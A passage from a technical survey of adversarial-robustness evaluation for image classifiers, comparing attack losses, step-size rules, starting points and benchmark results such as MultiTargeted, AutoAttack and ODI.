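The collapsed network in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* had 73% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD. Its gradients had an average length of 0.397, about twenty times the average for the PGD-trained network. On networks like this, the loss rises steeply close to the image and then drops, so one large step overshoots the peak. A second network trained with the same method and budget did not collapse and kept 27.5% accuracy under PGD, which illustrates how unstable this kind of training is.

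On a collapsed network, an attack that takes one large step along the gradient fails, but PGD still finds adversarial examples because its smaller steps follow the curvature of the loss surface. The comparison is useful mainly because it shows what sharp curvature looks like, and the slices of PGD-trained networks do not look like that.

TRADES trains a network to classify unaltered images correctly and to keep its output on a perturbed image close to its output on the original. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that PGD overestimates the robustness of networks from some TRADES training runs, and attributed this to gradient masking.

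The attack in TRADES maximizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities on the perturbed image differ from those on the original. The divergence has its minimum, zero, at the original image. The gradient there is also zero, so the attack has to start from a slightly different point. Uesato and colleagues point out that the attack can then make the network more confident in its prediction instead of less. Suppose the network gives its predicted class a probability of 0.80 on the original image and 0.82 at the random starting point. Raising the probability further increases the divergence, so the attack raises it.

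They suspect this is why, in their own training experiments, attacking the predicted label worked better than attacking the divergence. It could also make TRADES miss adversarial examples during training, although they did not test whether it causes the overestimation. Every gradient in such a run may be exact, so this is a search failure caused by the choice of loss.

The same flat starting point appears outside image classification. In *Towards Universal Solvers*, Sun (2025) attacks neural operators, networks that predict the solutions of physical equations. One of the losses measures how far the prediction moves from its original value, and its gradient is also zero before the attack changes the input. Sun also tested updates that move to the limit of the budget at each step. These were often strong on the Burgers and Darcy flow equations but could be too aggressive on the Navier–Stokes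 equations for fluid flow, where smaller accumulated steps were more stable. How far an attack can safely follow one gradient thus seems to depend on the problem as well as the training method.

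## Experiments that change the attack's loss function

The surface that PGD climbs depends on the loss function as well as the network. An evaluator can keep the network, images and perturbation budget fixed, change only the loss, and count the images on which the new attack succeeds and the old one failed. For each of these images, the new attack proves that the old one missed an adversarial example within the budget. Its success also helps explain the miss. Both attacks use gradients of the same logits, so the network's gradients were good enough to lead to an adversarial example.

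This inference can be wrong because cross-entropy flattens out when a network is very confident, so a different loss may succeed only by restoring a gradient that cross-entropy had masked. Published attacks also tend to change the step size or the number of restarts along with the loss, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

### One wrong class at a time

The wrong class with the highest logit can differ from one part of the box to another. PGD on the margin raises whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, even if that class can never overtake the true one inside the box. Gowal and colleagues avoid this with an attack called MultiTargeted. It assigns a wrong class t to each restart and maximizes

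$$L_t = z_t - z_y$$

On a data set with ten classes, nine restarts target each wrong class once. The target only sets the direction of the search, and the attack counts any misclassification as a success. To save time, the attack can target only the few wrong classes with the highest logits.

Gowal and colleagues explain the advantage with a classifier that has one input and three classes. Suppose the true class is 0, the input may change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the logits satisfy

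$$z_1 - z_0 = -1 + 0.8\,\delta \qquad\qquad z_2 - z_0 = -1 - 1.5\,\delta$$

The first difference never rises above −0.2, so the classifier never predicts class 1. The second reaches 0.5 at δ = −1, where the classifier predicts class 2. The margin is the larger of the two differences, and its graph is a V with its lowest point at δ = 0. If PGD starts to the right of 0, it increases the first difference until it stops at δ = 1, where the margin is −0.2. It finds the adversarial example only if it starts to the left of 0.

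One random start therefore succeeds half the time, and at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. MultiTargeted uses one of its two restarts for each wrong class. In the run for class 2, the slope is the same everywhere, so the attack moves left from any starting point and always succeeds. Gowal and colleagues also draw a harder case, where class 2 is ahead of class 1 only near the left end. In that case, two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed only 25% of the time.

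To see how common this is, they repeated the experiment a million times with weights and biases drawn at random between −1 and 1. Among the three-class classifiers that had an adversarial example, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. It never failed when both wrong classes were reachable, because either both lie in the same direction and every start leads there, or they lie at opposite ends and PGD succeeds at either end. When only one wrong class was reachable, the success rate was 92.39%. Gowal and colleagues point out that good classifiers typically have few reachable wrong classes, so this kind of failure should matter more as networks become more robust.

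### A guarantee that needs linear logits

The same reasoning applies to any number of pixels and classes. The highest margin in the box is

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \; \max_{t \neq y} \,(z_t - z_y) \;=\; \max_{t \neq y} \; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \,(z_t - z_y)$$

On the right, the attacker maximizes each logit difference separately and keeps the best result. The two sides are equal for every network because the order of the two maxima doesn't matter. If the logits are linear throughout the box, so is each difference, and gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal local maximum in any run. This gives Gowal and colleagues' theorem that, with linear logits and C classes, MultiTargeted always finds an optimal perturbation within C − 1 restarts.

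Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee, even on a linear classifier. The largest of several linear functions is convex, like the V above, and can have separate peaks at several corners of the box. This limits what we can conclude from a smooth loss surface. If the margin is linear, PGD with enough steps will find an adversarial example if one exists. But a network with ten linear logits has a margin with kinks, so PGD can miss one.

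The guarantee doesn't hold for deep networks, because a single logit difference can have several peaks. The two-pixel example from earlier has only two classes, so MultiTargeted's loss is the same as the margin, and the attack ends at the same wrong corner. Gowal and colleagues also construct a case with an irregularly shaped set of allowed changes in which the ordinary margin does better, though shifting the input slightly reverses the result. A run on the margin can switch to another wrong class during the ascent, which a MultiTargeted run can't do.

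How well the guarantee holds in practice should depend on how linear the logits are. Gowal and colleagues computed the logits' gradients at a hundred random points in the box around test images. In a linear network, each logit has the same gradient everywhere, so they checked how concentrated the gradients were in a few directions. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks were close to linear, while MNIST networks of the usual size were much less linear.

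### MultiTargeted on the public networks

Gowal and colleagues compared MultiTargeted with ordinary PGD, using the same number of gradient computations for both. They tuned ordinary PGD's loss, step size and update rule separately for each network. Every run took 1,000 steps. Ordinary PGD had 1,800 restarts on MNIST and 180 on CIFAR-10, while MultiTargeted had 200 and 20, respectively, for each of the nine wrong classes. The "mixed" attack adds the ordinary margin as a tenth loss, which takes about 11% more computation. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each attack.

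| Network | Budget | Tuned PGD | MultiTargeted | Mixed | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.36% | 88.18% |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% | 44.03% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

On CIFAR-10, 180 restarts of a tuned PGD attack missed at least 48 images on the first network and 65 on the TRADES network, or about 1% and 2% of the vulnerable images. Gowal and colleagues report that one MultiTargeted restart per wrong class beat ordinary PGD with hundreds of restarts, and that PGD's results barely improved as they added more. We would expect this from the three-class example when only a few starting points lie on the right side of the V.

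On MNIST the order was reversed. Ordinary PGD reduced accuracy to 88.21%, slightly lower than the mixed attack's 88.36%, and missed only three digits on which the other two attacks succeeded. Gowal and colleagues attribute this to the less linear logits, which create many local peaks and make varied starting points more useful than a choice of target. Results from a much smaller and more linear MNIST network support their explanation, since with equal computation MultiTargeted reduced accuracy to 73.56%, compared with 74.13% for PGD.

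In one case, tuning the attack lowered accuracy more than changing its loss did. The public leaderboard for TRADES listed 56.53% accuracy under a standard 1,000-step attack. Gowal and colleagues' tuned PGD lowered this to 54.05% with only 50 steps and 20 restarts, and changing the loss as well lowered it to 53.07%.

Changing the loss can also change how defences rank. Gowal and colleagues attacked two versions of a 152-layer ImageNet network, one of which had extra layers meant to remove noise from its internal features. The denoising version looked more robust under ordinary PGD, but the two looked about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

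### Imbalanced gradients

Even after the attack has chosen a wrong class, the margin loss has two terms whose gradients can point in opposite directions. The margin's gradient is the sum of the gradients of the highest wrong-class logit and of −z_y, where z_y is the true-class logit. In a toy example from Ma and colleagues, the true-class term was much steeper than the wrong-class term and led the attack away from the only adversarial example. They call this imbalanced gradients.

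Their gradient imbalance ratio measures it on real images. It uses only the pixels where the two parts have opposite signs and sorts them by which part is larger. Let r₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the margin's gradient over the pixels where the wrong-class part is larger, and r₂ the same sum over the pixels where the true-class part is larger. The ratio is

$$\text{GIR} = \max\left(\frac{r_1}{r_2}, \frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)$$

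Suppose the wrong-class part is (0.1, −0.2, 0.5, 0.3) on four pixels and the true-class part is (−0.5, 0.8, −0.3, 0.2). The margin's gradient is their sum, (−0.4, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5). The fourth pixel is excluded because both parts have the same sign there. The true-class part is larger in magnitude on the first two pixels, so r₂ = 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The wrong-class part is larger on the third, so r₁ = 0.2, and the ratio r₂/r₁ is 5.

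Ma and colleagues then ran twenty-step PGD on each part of the margin alone. On a network from standard adversarial training, neither part did as well as the full margin. On four other defences with high ratios, raising only the wrong-class logit succeeded more often than raising the full margin.

The attack they built on this result, Margin Decomposition, takes 100 steps. For the first 20 it raises only one of the margin's two parts, switching parts at each restart, and for the remaining 80 it raises the full margin. A targeted version does the same for each wrong class. Ma and colleagues tested 17 variants of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The table shows the remaining accuracy for six of them.

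| Training method | PGD | Margin Decomposition | MultiTargeted | Targeted Margin Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% | 44.67% | 44.49% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 52.74% | 52.61% | 52.51% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 45.07% | 66.30% | 37.54% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 42.16% | 43.37% | 36.72% |
| Bilateral | 61.20% | 39.39% | 57.51% | 37.03% |
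| Sensible | 60.61% | 39.91% | 48.40% | 34.87% |

Bilateral training perturbs the labels as well as the images, and sensible training stops perturbing an image once its loss passes a threshold. Ma and colleagues count a defence as affected if Margin Decomposition beat the best of four other untargeted attacks by more than two points. Six defences qualify: the last four in the table, with gaps of 2.73 to 6.41 points, and JARN-AT1 and MMA, with gaps of 2.04 and 2.57. The MMA result is uncertain because its accuracy on unaltered images is swapped with another defence's between two of the paper's tables, so the paper may have mixed up their results.

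Margin Decomposition also starts with much larger steps than the PGD it was compared with, so the table does not isolate the effect of the loss. Two other experiments come closer. In the first, Ma and colleagues changed only the losses in SPSA. Its success rate rose from 24.8% to 40.3% on adversarial interpolation, from 28.2% to 45.6% on feature scattering and from 37.9% to 48.8% on sensible training. SPSA estimates slopes from loss values alone, without using the network's own gradients, so incorrect gradients can't explain the improvement.

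The second experiment tested label smoothing as a suspected cause, since three of the affected defences use it. Label smoothing trains a network to spread some probability evenly over the wrong classes. Ma and colleagues suspected that this shrinks the gradients of the wrong-class logits, so that the true-class logit dominates the gradient the attack follows. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under Margin Decomposition barely changed, going from 44.70% to 44.54%. Nearly all of the apparent gain therefore came from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that existed.

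Ma and colleagues distinguish the effect from obfuscated gradients because the four most affected defences show no sign of them in the usual tests. Against the adversarial interpolation defence, for example, PGD succeeded on 27.5% of images, more than single-step FGSM (23.1%), SPSA (24.8%) or adversarial examples transferred from another network (10.9%). PGD succeeded on every image when the perturbation could be any size. For 1,000 images on which PGD had failed, a search of 100,000 random points within the allowed perturbation of each image found no adversarial examples.

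These tests are weaker evidence than they seem because most of them compare PGD with attacks that raise a similar loss and so share its problem. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* also found large linearization errors in the networks trained with adversarial interpolation and feature scattering. Their gradients may therefore be accurate only over short distances, and the networks may have some masking in the narrow sense as well as the imbalance. The SPSA result still shows that the loss was part of the problem.

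The ratio does not predict how far PGD overestimates robustness. It describes the gradient at the original image and often decreases within the first few steps of an attack. The defence MART had a higher ratio than sensible training but kept 51.50% accuracy under Margin Decomposition, compared with 39.91% for sensible training.

For ordinary adversarial training, imbalance explains little. Splitting the margin improved on MultiTargeted by less than 0.2 points on the standard and TRADES networks, but by almost 29 points on the adversarial interpolation network.

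### AutoAttack's losses and its mix of attacks

An evaluator does not know in advance which loss will work against a new defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduces AutoAttack, which runs several different attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as vulnerable if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack is now the usual standard for comparing defences.

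One of its ingredients is a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number leaves all predictions unchanged, but it changes the cross-entropy drastically. With logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for frog, the cross-entropy of a cat picture is 0.23. With logits ten times as large it is about 0.0000003, and its gradient is almost zero. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by another gap between logits:

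$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example the loss is −1.5/3.5, or about −0.43, at either scale. The denominator also affects the direction of the search. While the network is still correct, the attack can raise the loss by bringing the second class closer to the first or by pushing the third class down, so it tends towards images where only one wrong class is close to overtaking the correct one.

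The targeted version replaces the highest wrong class with a chosen class t:

$$\text{Targeted DLR} = \frac{z_t - z_y}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)}$$

The fourth logit keeps the loss from becoming constant when the target is the third-highest class. With the earlier denominator, the loss would then equal −1 for every correctly classified image, and its gradient would be zero.

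AutoAttack has four parts:

- APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, runs once on cross-entropy.
- APGD runs on targeted DLR, once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits.
- FAB, also with nine targets, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of raising a loss within a fixed budget.
- Square changes random patches of the image for up to 5,000 tries and uses no gradients.

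Croce and Hein ran it on 49 networks without random components. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the network's original paper had reported, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten percentage points. The table compares the attack's parts on some adversarially trained networks.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
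| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 60.17% | 56.27% | 56.81% | 66.37% | 56.03% |
| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 64.42% | 37.29% | 38.48% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

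AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 0.7 to 4.1 points more than a single cross-entropy run on the first three networks, and by 28 and 35 points more on the next two. The paper lists larger drops relative to the original evaluations, such as 3.00 points for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but it uses 47.04% as the earlier accuracy, while the original paper gives 45.8% for its hardest test. On MNIST, nearly all of the additional drop comes from Square, which is well suited to attacking the threshold filters in that network's first layer.

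The change of scale and the choice of targets seem to help on different networks. Averaged over 43 defences, including many broken ones, APGD left 54.00% accuracy with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin and 48.53% with untargeted DLR. But on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, untargeted DLR with five restarts left 46.03%, making it a weaker attack than one run on cross-entropy. Aiming DLR at nine classes lowered this to 44.28%. On the network of Uesato and colleagues, adding targets lowered accuracy from 62.03% to 56.27%.

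The targeted attack did better than the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in a hundred classes) and ImageNet, but worse on most MNIST networks. Gowal and colleagues had found the same pattern. Targeting may not account for the whole gain, because the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five.

### Newer losses and current benchmark scores

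Later attacks have refined the loss further, and the gains on leading networks have become small. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, replace logits with probabilities and maximize p_max − p_y, where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max that of the most likely wrong class. The gradient of this probability margin is

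$$\nabla (p_{max} - p_y) = p_y \, \nabla(-\log p_y) + p_{max} \, \nabla(\log p_{max})$$

The first term lowers the true class's score, as cross-entropy does, and the second raises the leading wrong class's score. The ordinary margin weights the two terms equally. In the cat example the weights are about 0.80 and 0.18, so the attack begins mainly by lowering the true class's score and gives the wrong class more weight as the gap between the two scores narrows.

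Xie and colleagues ran 100-step PGD on 29 of the highest-ranked networks from RobustBench, changing only the attack's loss. For one of the top CIFAR-10 networks, accuracy under attack was 73.98% with cross-entropy, 72.03% with DLR, 71.94% with the ordinary margin and 71.76% with the probability margin. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the probability margin lowered accuracy by an average of 1.22 points more than the best of the other three losses. Cross-entropy sometimes beat the ordinary margin there, so the ranking of the older losses depends on the dataset.

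These experiments isolate search failure. On that CIFAR-10 network, switching the loss from cross-entropy to the probability margin exposed a net 222 additional adversarial examples among 10,000 images. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is lower still, at 71.10%.

Attacks in this family appear to lower robust accuracy only slightly further than AutoAttack does. Xie and colleagues combined an attack based on their loss with targeted APGD, and the combination lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in a quarter of the time. They also pooled 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 networks, and on nine of these the pool found adversarial examples for only 7 to 18 more images than AutoAttack. On the tenth, which combines two networks through a third, the gap was 0.99 points.

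*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents another loss, which rescales the logits before computing cross-entropy. On one leading network, accuracy was 65.95% under the attack using this loss and 65.87% under AutoAttack, so the attack nearly matched AutoAttack but did not beat it.

An abbreviated evaluation can easily hide differences of this size. To reduce computation, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB, shortens the attack from 100 steps to 40, and makes other cuts. Its reported accuracies are about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard.

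RobustBench lists two figures for each network, its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached. A very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million synthetic images ranks first for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, and the leaderboard lists no attack that lowers the second figure. The leaderboard is dated, though, because the 98 robust networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) counts on it are all from 2018 to 2024. Xie and colleagues did not attack the current leader.

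Adding MultiTargeted to AutoAttack lowers the accuracy RobustBench records for eleven other networks by 0.01 to 0.13 points, or 1 to 13 images out of 10,000. The large corrections are for networks with unusual components. MeanSparse, for instance, modifies the leading network by adding an operation that removes small variations in its internal features. The modified network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 75.28%, an apparent improvement of 1.57 points. An attack that replaced the operation with a smoother one when computing gradients lowered this to 73.10%, below the original network's accuracy. AutoAttack had failed because of gradient masking in the narrow sense, and a better gradient fixed the problem without a new loss.

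Close agreement between many losses does not prove that few adversarial examples remain. On the two-pixel network, PGD started from the original image goes to the same wrong corner with cross-entropy, the margin and the probability margin. Gradient attacks on a real network can likewise agree to within a few images and still all miss adversarial examples for a larger set of images.

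## Experiments that change steps, starting points and arithmetic

Besides the loss, an evaluator can vary the size and direction of each step, the number of steps, the starting point and the arithmetic used to compute the gradient. As with the loss, a comparison is most informative when only one of these changes.

### Step size

Suppose an attack may change one pixel by an amount a between −8 and 8, and the margin is

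$$m = 0.5 - |a - 7|$$

The network misclassifies the image only if *a* is between 6.5 and 7.5. With a fixed step of 4, signed PGD moves *a* from 0 to 4 and then to 8, where the gradient points back. It then alternates between 4 and 8, so extra steps don't help even though every gradient is correct. With a step of 1, it would reach 7 after seven steps.

Small steps have drawbacks too, because they cover less distance and tend to climb whichever peak is nearest. APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack, therefore begins with steps of 2ε, which can carry a pixel from one end of its range to the other. Croce and Hein let it reduce the step at fixed checkpoints, which come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 in a 100-step run. APGD halves the step at a checkpoint in either of two cases:

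- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since.

After halving the step, APGD returns to the best image it has found. In the one-pixel example, ignoring momentum, the step shrinks from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and then 1. The attack then moves from 8 to 7 and succeeds.

Croce and Hein compared this rule with fixed step sizes. Every attack used cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts. The table shows the accuracy remaining after each attack.

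| Network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Step ε/4 with momentum | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.81% | 44.56% |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.28% | 55.24% | 56.24% | 55.21% | 55.08% |
| Uesato and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 60.78% | 60.72% | 61.87% | 60.58% | 59.86% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 90.29% | 89.40% |
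| Feature scattering, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 66.50% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.69% | 71.42% | 62.52% | 71.48% | 69.36% |

On the first four networks, the two smaller steps gave almost the same accuracy, and the step of 2ε was worse by 1.0 to 1.6 points. APGD found a net 13 to 89 more adversarial examples per 10,000 images than PGD with momentum. Oscillation therefore seems to explain few of PGD's misses on these networks when the step size is sensible.

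The pattern reverses on the last two networks. Steps of 2ε lowered accuracy by about nine points more than smaller steps without momentum, and also lowered it more than APGD did. Croce and Hein suspect that such defences make the loss unsuitable for ordinary gradient ascent, and that huge steps work better because they act like an informed random search.

More steps do not make up for a fixed step size. Croce and Hein found that in runs of 1,000 steps, the loss usually levelled off after the first few. When they gave APGD more steps, its loss rose more slowly at first but ended higher.

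### Direction

PGD follows the signs of the gradient because they give the largest predicted rise in the loss when each pixel may move by at most α. If the loss were a straight line with gradient g, a signed step would raise it by α‖g‖₁. A step along the raw gradient, scaled so that the fastest pixel moves by α, would raise it by

$$\alpha \, \frac{\sum_i g_i^2}{\max_i |g_i|}$$

For the earlier three-pixel gradient (0.03, −0.4, 0.0001) and α = 2, the two predictions are 0.86 and 0.80. They are close because one pixel has a much larger gradient than the others. When thousands of pixels have gradients of varying size, a raw step moves most of them much less than a signed step does.

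Raw gradient steps could still work better than signed steps if many tiny gradient entries have unreliable signs. Croce and Hein used signed steps in all their attacks with a per-pixel budget, so their results do not show how many adversarial examples attacks with raw gradient steps would find.

Their table isolates the effect of momentum, which adds part of the previous move to the current one. At a step size of ε/4, momentum lowered accuracy by 0.02 to 0.14 points on the first three CIFAR-10 networks and by 0.59 points on MNIST.

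Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, changed the direction more drastically. On a long, narrow ridge, the gradient points mostly across the ridge, so ordinary ascent zigzags. The conjugate gradient method corrects for this by combining the current gradient gᵏ with the previous direction sᵏ⁻¹:

$$s^k = g^k + \beta^k s^{k-1}, \qquad \beta^k = \frac{\langle g^k,\; g^k - g^{k-1} \rangle}{\langle s^{k-1},\; g^{k-1} - g^k \rangle}$$

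On a dome-shaped quadratic function of n variables, the conjugate gradient method reaches the top within n steps if every step has the ideal length. Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG), the attack by Yamamura and colleagues, has no such guarantee. It moves along the signs of the search direction sᵏ and uses APGD's step-size rule, but not its momentum.

Yamamura and colleagues ran APGD and ACG on the margin loss with 100 steps and five restarts. ACG succeeded on more images than APGD for 63 of 64 networks from RobustBench, by between 0.14 and 1.18 percentage points on 62 of them. A single ACG run matched or beat five APGD runs on about three quarters of the networks.

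The remaining gain was 6.10 points, on a network from MMA training, a variant of adversarial training meant to increase the distance from each image to its nearest adversarial example. To see when the new direction mattered, Yamamura and colleagues switched methods partway through the attack on this network. Using conjugate directions only while the step was 2ε gave the same 55.77% success rate as using them throughout. Using ordinary gradients for that first phase and conjugate directions afterwards gave 50.85%, barely above APGD's 49.67%. The choice of direction therefore mattered far more during the early moves across the box than during the later, finer ones.

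Under ACG, the leading wrong class also changed more often during the search, on 42.47% of CIFAR-10 images compared with 1.36% under APGD. On 96.14% of the images where only ACG succeeded, the two attacks ended with different leading wrong classes. Much of ACG's advantage may come from moving away from a wrong class that the attack can't reach, the same problem that targeted losses address. On the MMA network, Croce and Hein's targeted APGD did better still, leaving 41.74% accuracy compared with 44.23% under ACG.

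Yamamura and colleagues also found that APGD moved less than ACG between steps, because projection back into the box cancelled much of its movement. This happens when pixels are already at their limits and the gradient still points outwards, as one would expect if the attack had settled in the wrong corner of the box.

A follow-up by Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024), *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, changes both the direction and the step size to move successive points further apart, so its results cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

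### Starting points

The simplest way to vary the starting point is to run the attack again. Croce and Hein report accuracy after one run and after five runs of APGD on cross-entropy. The four additional runs lowered accuracy by 0.19 points on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, 0.20 on the TRADES network and 0.31 on the network of Uesato and colleagues. On MNIST, they lowered it by 1.17 points.

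Random starts may help so little on CIFAR-10 because the network's logits are nearly the same at all of them. In *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020) found that the logits of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at two uniformly random starts were only 0.38 apart on average.

Output-diversified initialization (ODI) spreads out the starting points in logit space. For each restart, it draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class and takes two signed gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the logits. For example, if the weights are 0.2 for cat, 0.9 for dog and −0.7 for frog, the steps raise 0.2z_cat + 0.9z_dog − 0.7z_frog. Ordinary PGD then continues from there. ODI increased the average distance between starts to 6.41, compared with 0.43 for the same number of ordinary PGD steps.

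Tashiro and colleagues compared random starts with output diversified initialization (ODI), giving each 20 restarts and the same total number of gradient steps. Compared with random starts, ODI lowered accuracy under attack from 46.06% to 44.45% on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, from 90.31% to 90.21% on their MNIST network, and from 43.5% to 42.3% on an ImageNet network.

This test isolates the effect of the starting point, but its CIFAR-10 baseline was fairly weak. With five restarts of 100 steps, Croce and Hein's plain PGD reached 44.83% on a version of the same network. An attack from ordinary starts could therefore probably find many of the 161 additional adversarial examples with more steps or a different loss.

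ODI's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation. With 20 restarts of 150 steps, or 3,000 gradient steps per image, it reduced accuracy to 44.00%. The attack by Gowal and colleagues that mixes the margin with targeted losses reduced it to 44.03% after at least 180,000 steps.

Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helps less on MNIST because the MNIST network is more linear. However, measurements by Gowal and colleagues suggest the opposite. Another explanation is that ODI changes which wrong class is ahead when PGD begins. This should matter most when the logits are nearly linear, since PGD then tends to keep raising the logit of the wrong class that was ahead at the start.

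### Vanishing loss, kinks and too few steps

Lee and Chandrakasan studied three reasons why an attack can fail on an ordinary network, and proposed a repair for each.

One cause of failure is a cross-entropy loss so close to zero that its gradient becomes inaccurate. In one experiment, single-step FGSM was tested on a small CIFAR-10 network trained without any penalty on large weights. Where the attack failed, the loss averaged 0.0011 and the gap between the two highest logits averaged 18.73, compared with 0.0643 and 7.20 where it succeeded. The gradient was also about sixty times smaller where the attack failed.

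Dividing all logits by a constant makes the loss larger, but Lee and Chandrakasan found that aiming the loss at the second most likely class usually worked better. On the small network, with a budget of 4/255, aiming at that class reduced accuracy from 19.50% to 10.79% under FGSM and from 2.55% to 1.68% under PGD. The gain may not be purely numerical, because choosing a target also changes the direction of the search.

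The second problem comes from ReLUs and max pooling, an operation that outputs the largest of several values. The attack's changes to the input can switch a ReLU on or off or change which value is largest, so the original gradient no longer describes the network. One FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLUs and 20.60% of the pooling units. Lee and Chandrakasan kept these operations when computing the output but used smooth substitutes when computing gradients. This usually changed accuracy under PGD by less than a percentage point, because PGD's smaller steps cause fewer switches.

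Its success does not prove that the original gradient was masked. In the two-pixel example, the ReLU in 4max(0, b − 0.5) is off at the original image, so it adds nothing to the slope. Softplus, the smooth substitute that Lee and Chandrakasan used, has a slope of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(b - 0.5)}}$$

at the sharpness they chose. At b = 0 this is 0.27, so the last term adds 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 to the slope in b and changes it from −0.2 to 0.88. PGD would now climb towards (1, 1) and find an adversarial example. The altered gradient is less accurate than the original at the starting point, but it includes information about what happens when the ReLU turns on.

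The third problem is too few steps, as on the network with an unusually strong weight penalty. Lee and Chandrakasan tried to save steps by starting PGD along a direction in which the loss curves sharply. They estimated that direction by comparing the gradient at the image with the gradient a short distance δ away in a random direction d:

$$Hd \approx \frac{\nabla L(x + \delta d) - \nabla L(x)}{\delta}$$

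Here H is the Hessian. With five gradient computations in total, this starting point reduced accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%, and using another estimate of the curvature reduced it to 3.60%. Running many more ordinary steps still worked better.

Together, the repairs only slightly lowered accuracy under PGD for the one adversarially trained network in the main comparison, from 65.58% to 64.82% at a budget of 4/255. On a network trained with spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, accuracy fell from 7.50% to 2.25%.

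Lee and Chandrakasan also tested four certification-trained networks for which an exact solver had provided a lower bound on robust accuracy.

| Network | Budget | Lower bound | PGD | PGD with repairs | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A | 0.4 | 52.40% | 54.96% | 54.09% | 1.69 points |
| MNIST-B | 0.3 | 75.81% | 78.96% | 77.35% | 1.54 points |
| CIFAR-A | 2/255 | 49.80% | 51.76% | 51.18% | 1.38 points |
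| CIFAR-B | 8/255 | 22.40% | 23.49% | 22.86% | 0.46 points |

The repairs lowered accuracy by 0.58 to 1.61 points and closed 30% to 58% of the gap. Smoothing contributed most on the MNIST networks, and correcting the near-zero loss contributed most on the CIFAR-10 networks. For MNIST-A the bound is exact, so the remaining 1.69 points represent images that have adversarial examples the repaired attacks missed. On the other networks, some of the images in the remaining gap may be robust.

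### Rounding errors in cross-entropy

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, argue that numerical errors in the gradient are a fundamental reason why gradient attacks overestimate robustness. The gradient of cross-entropy is

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$$

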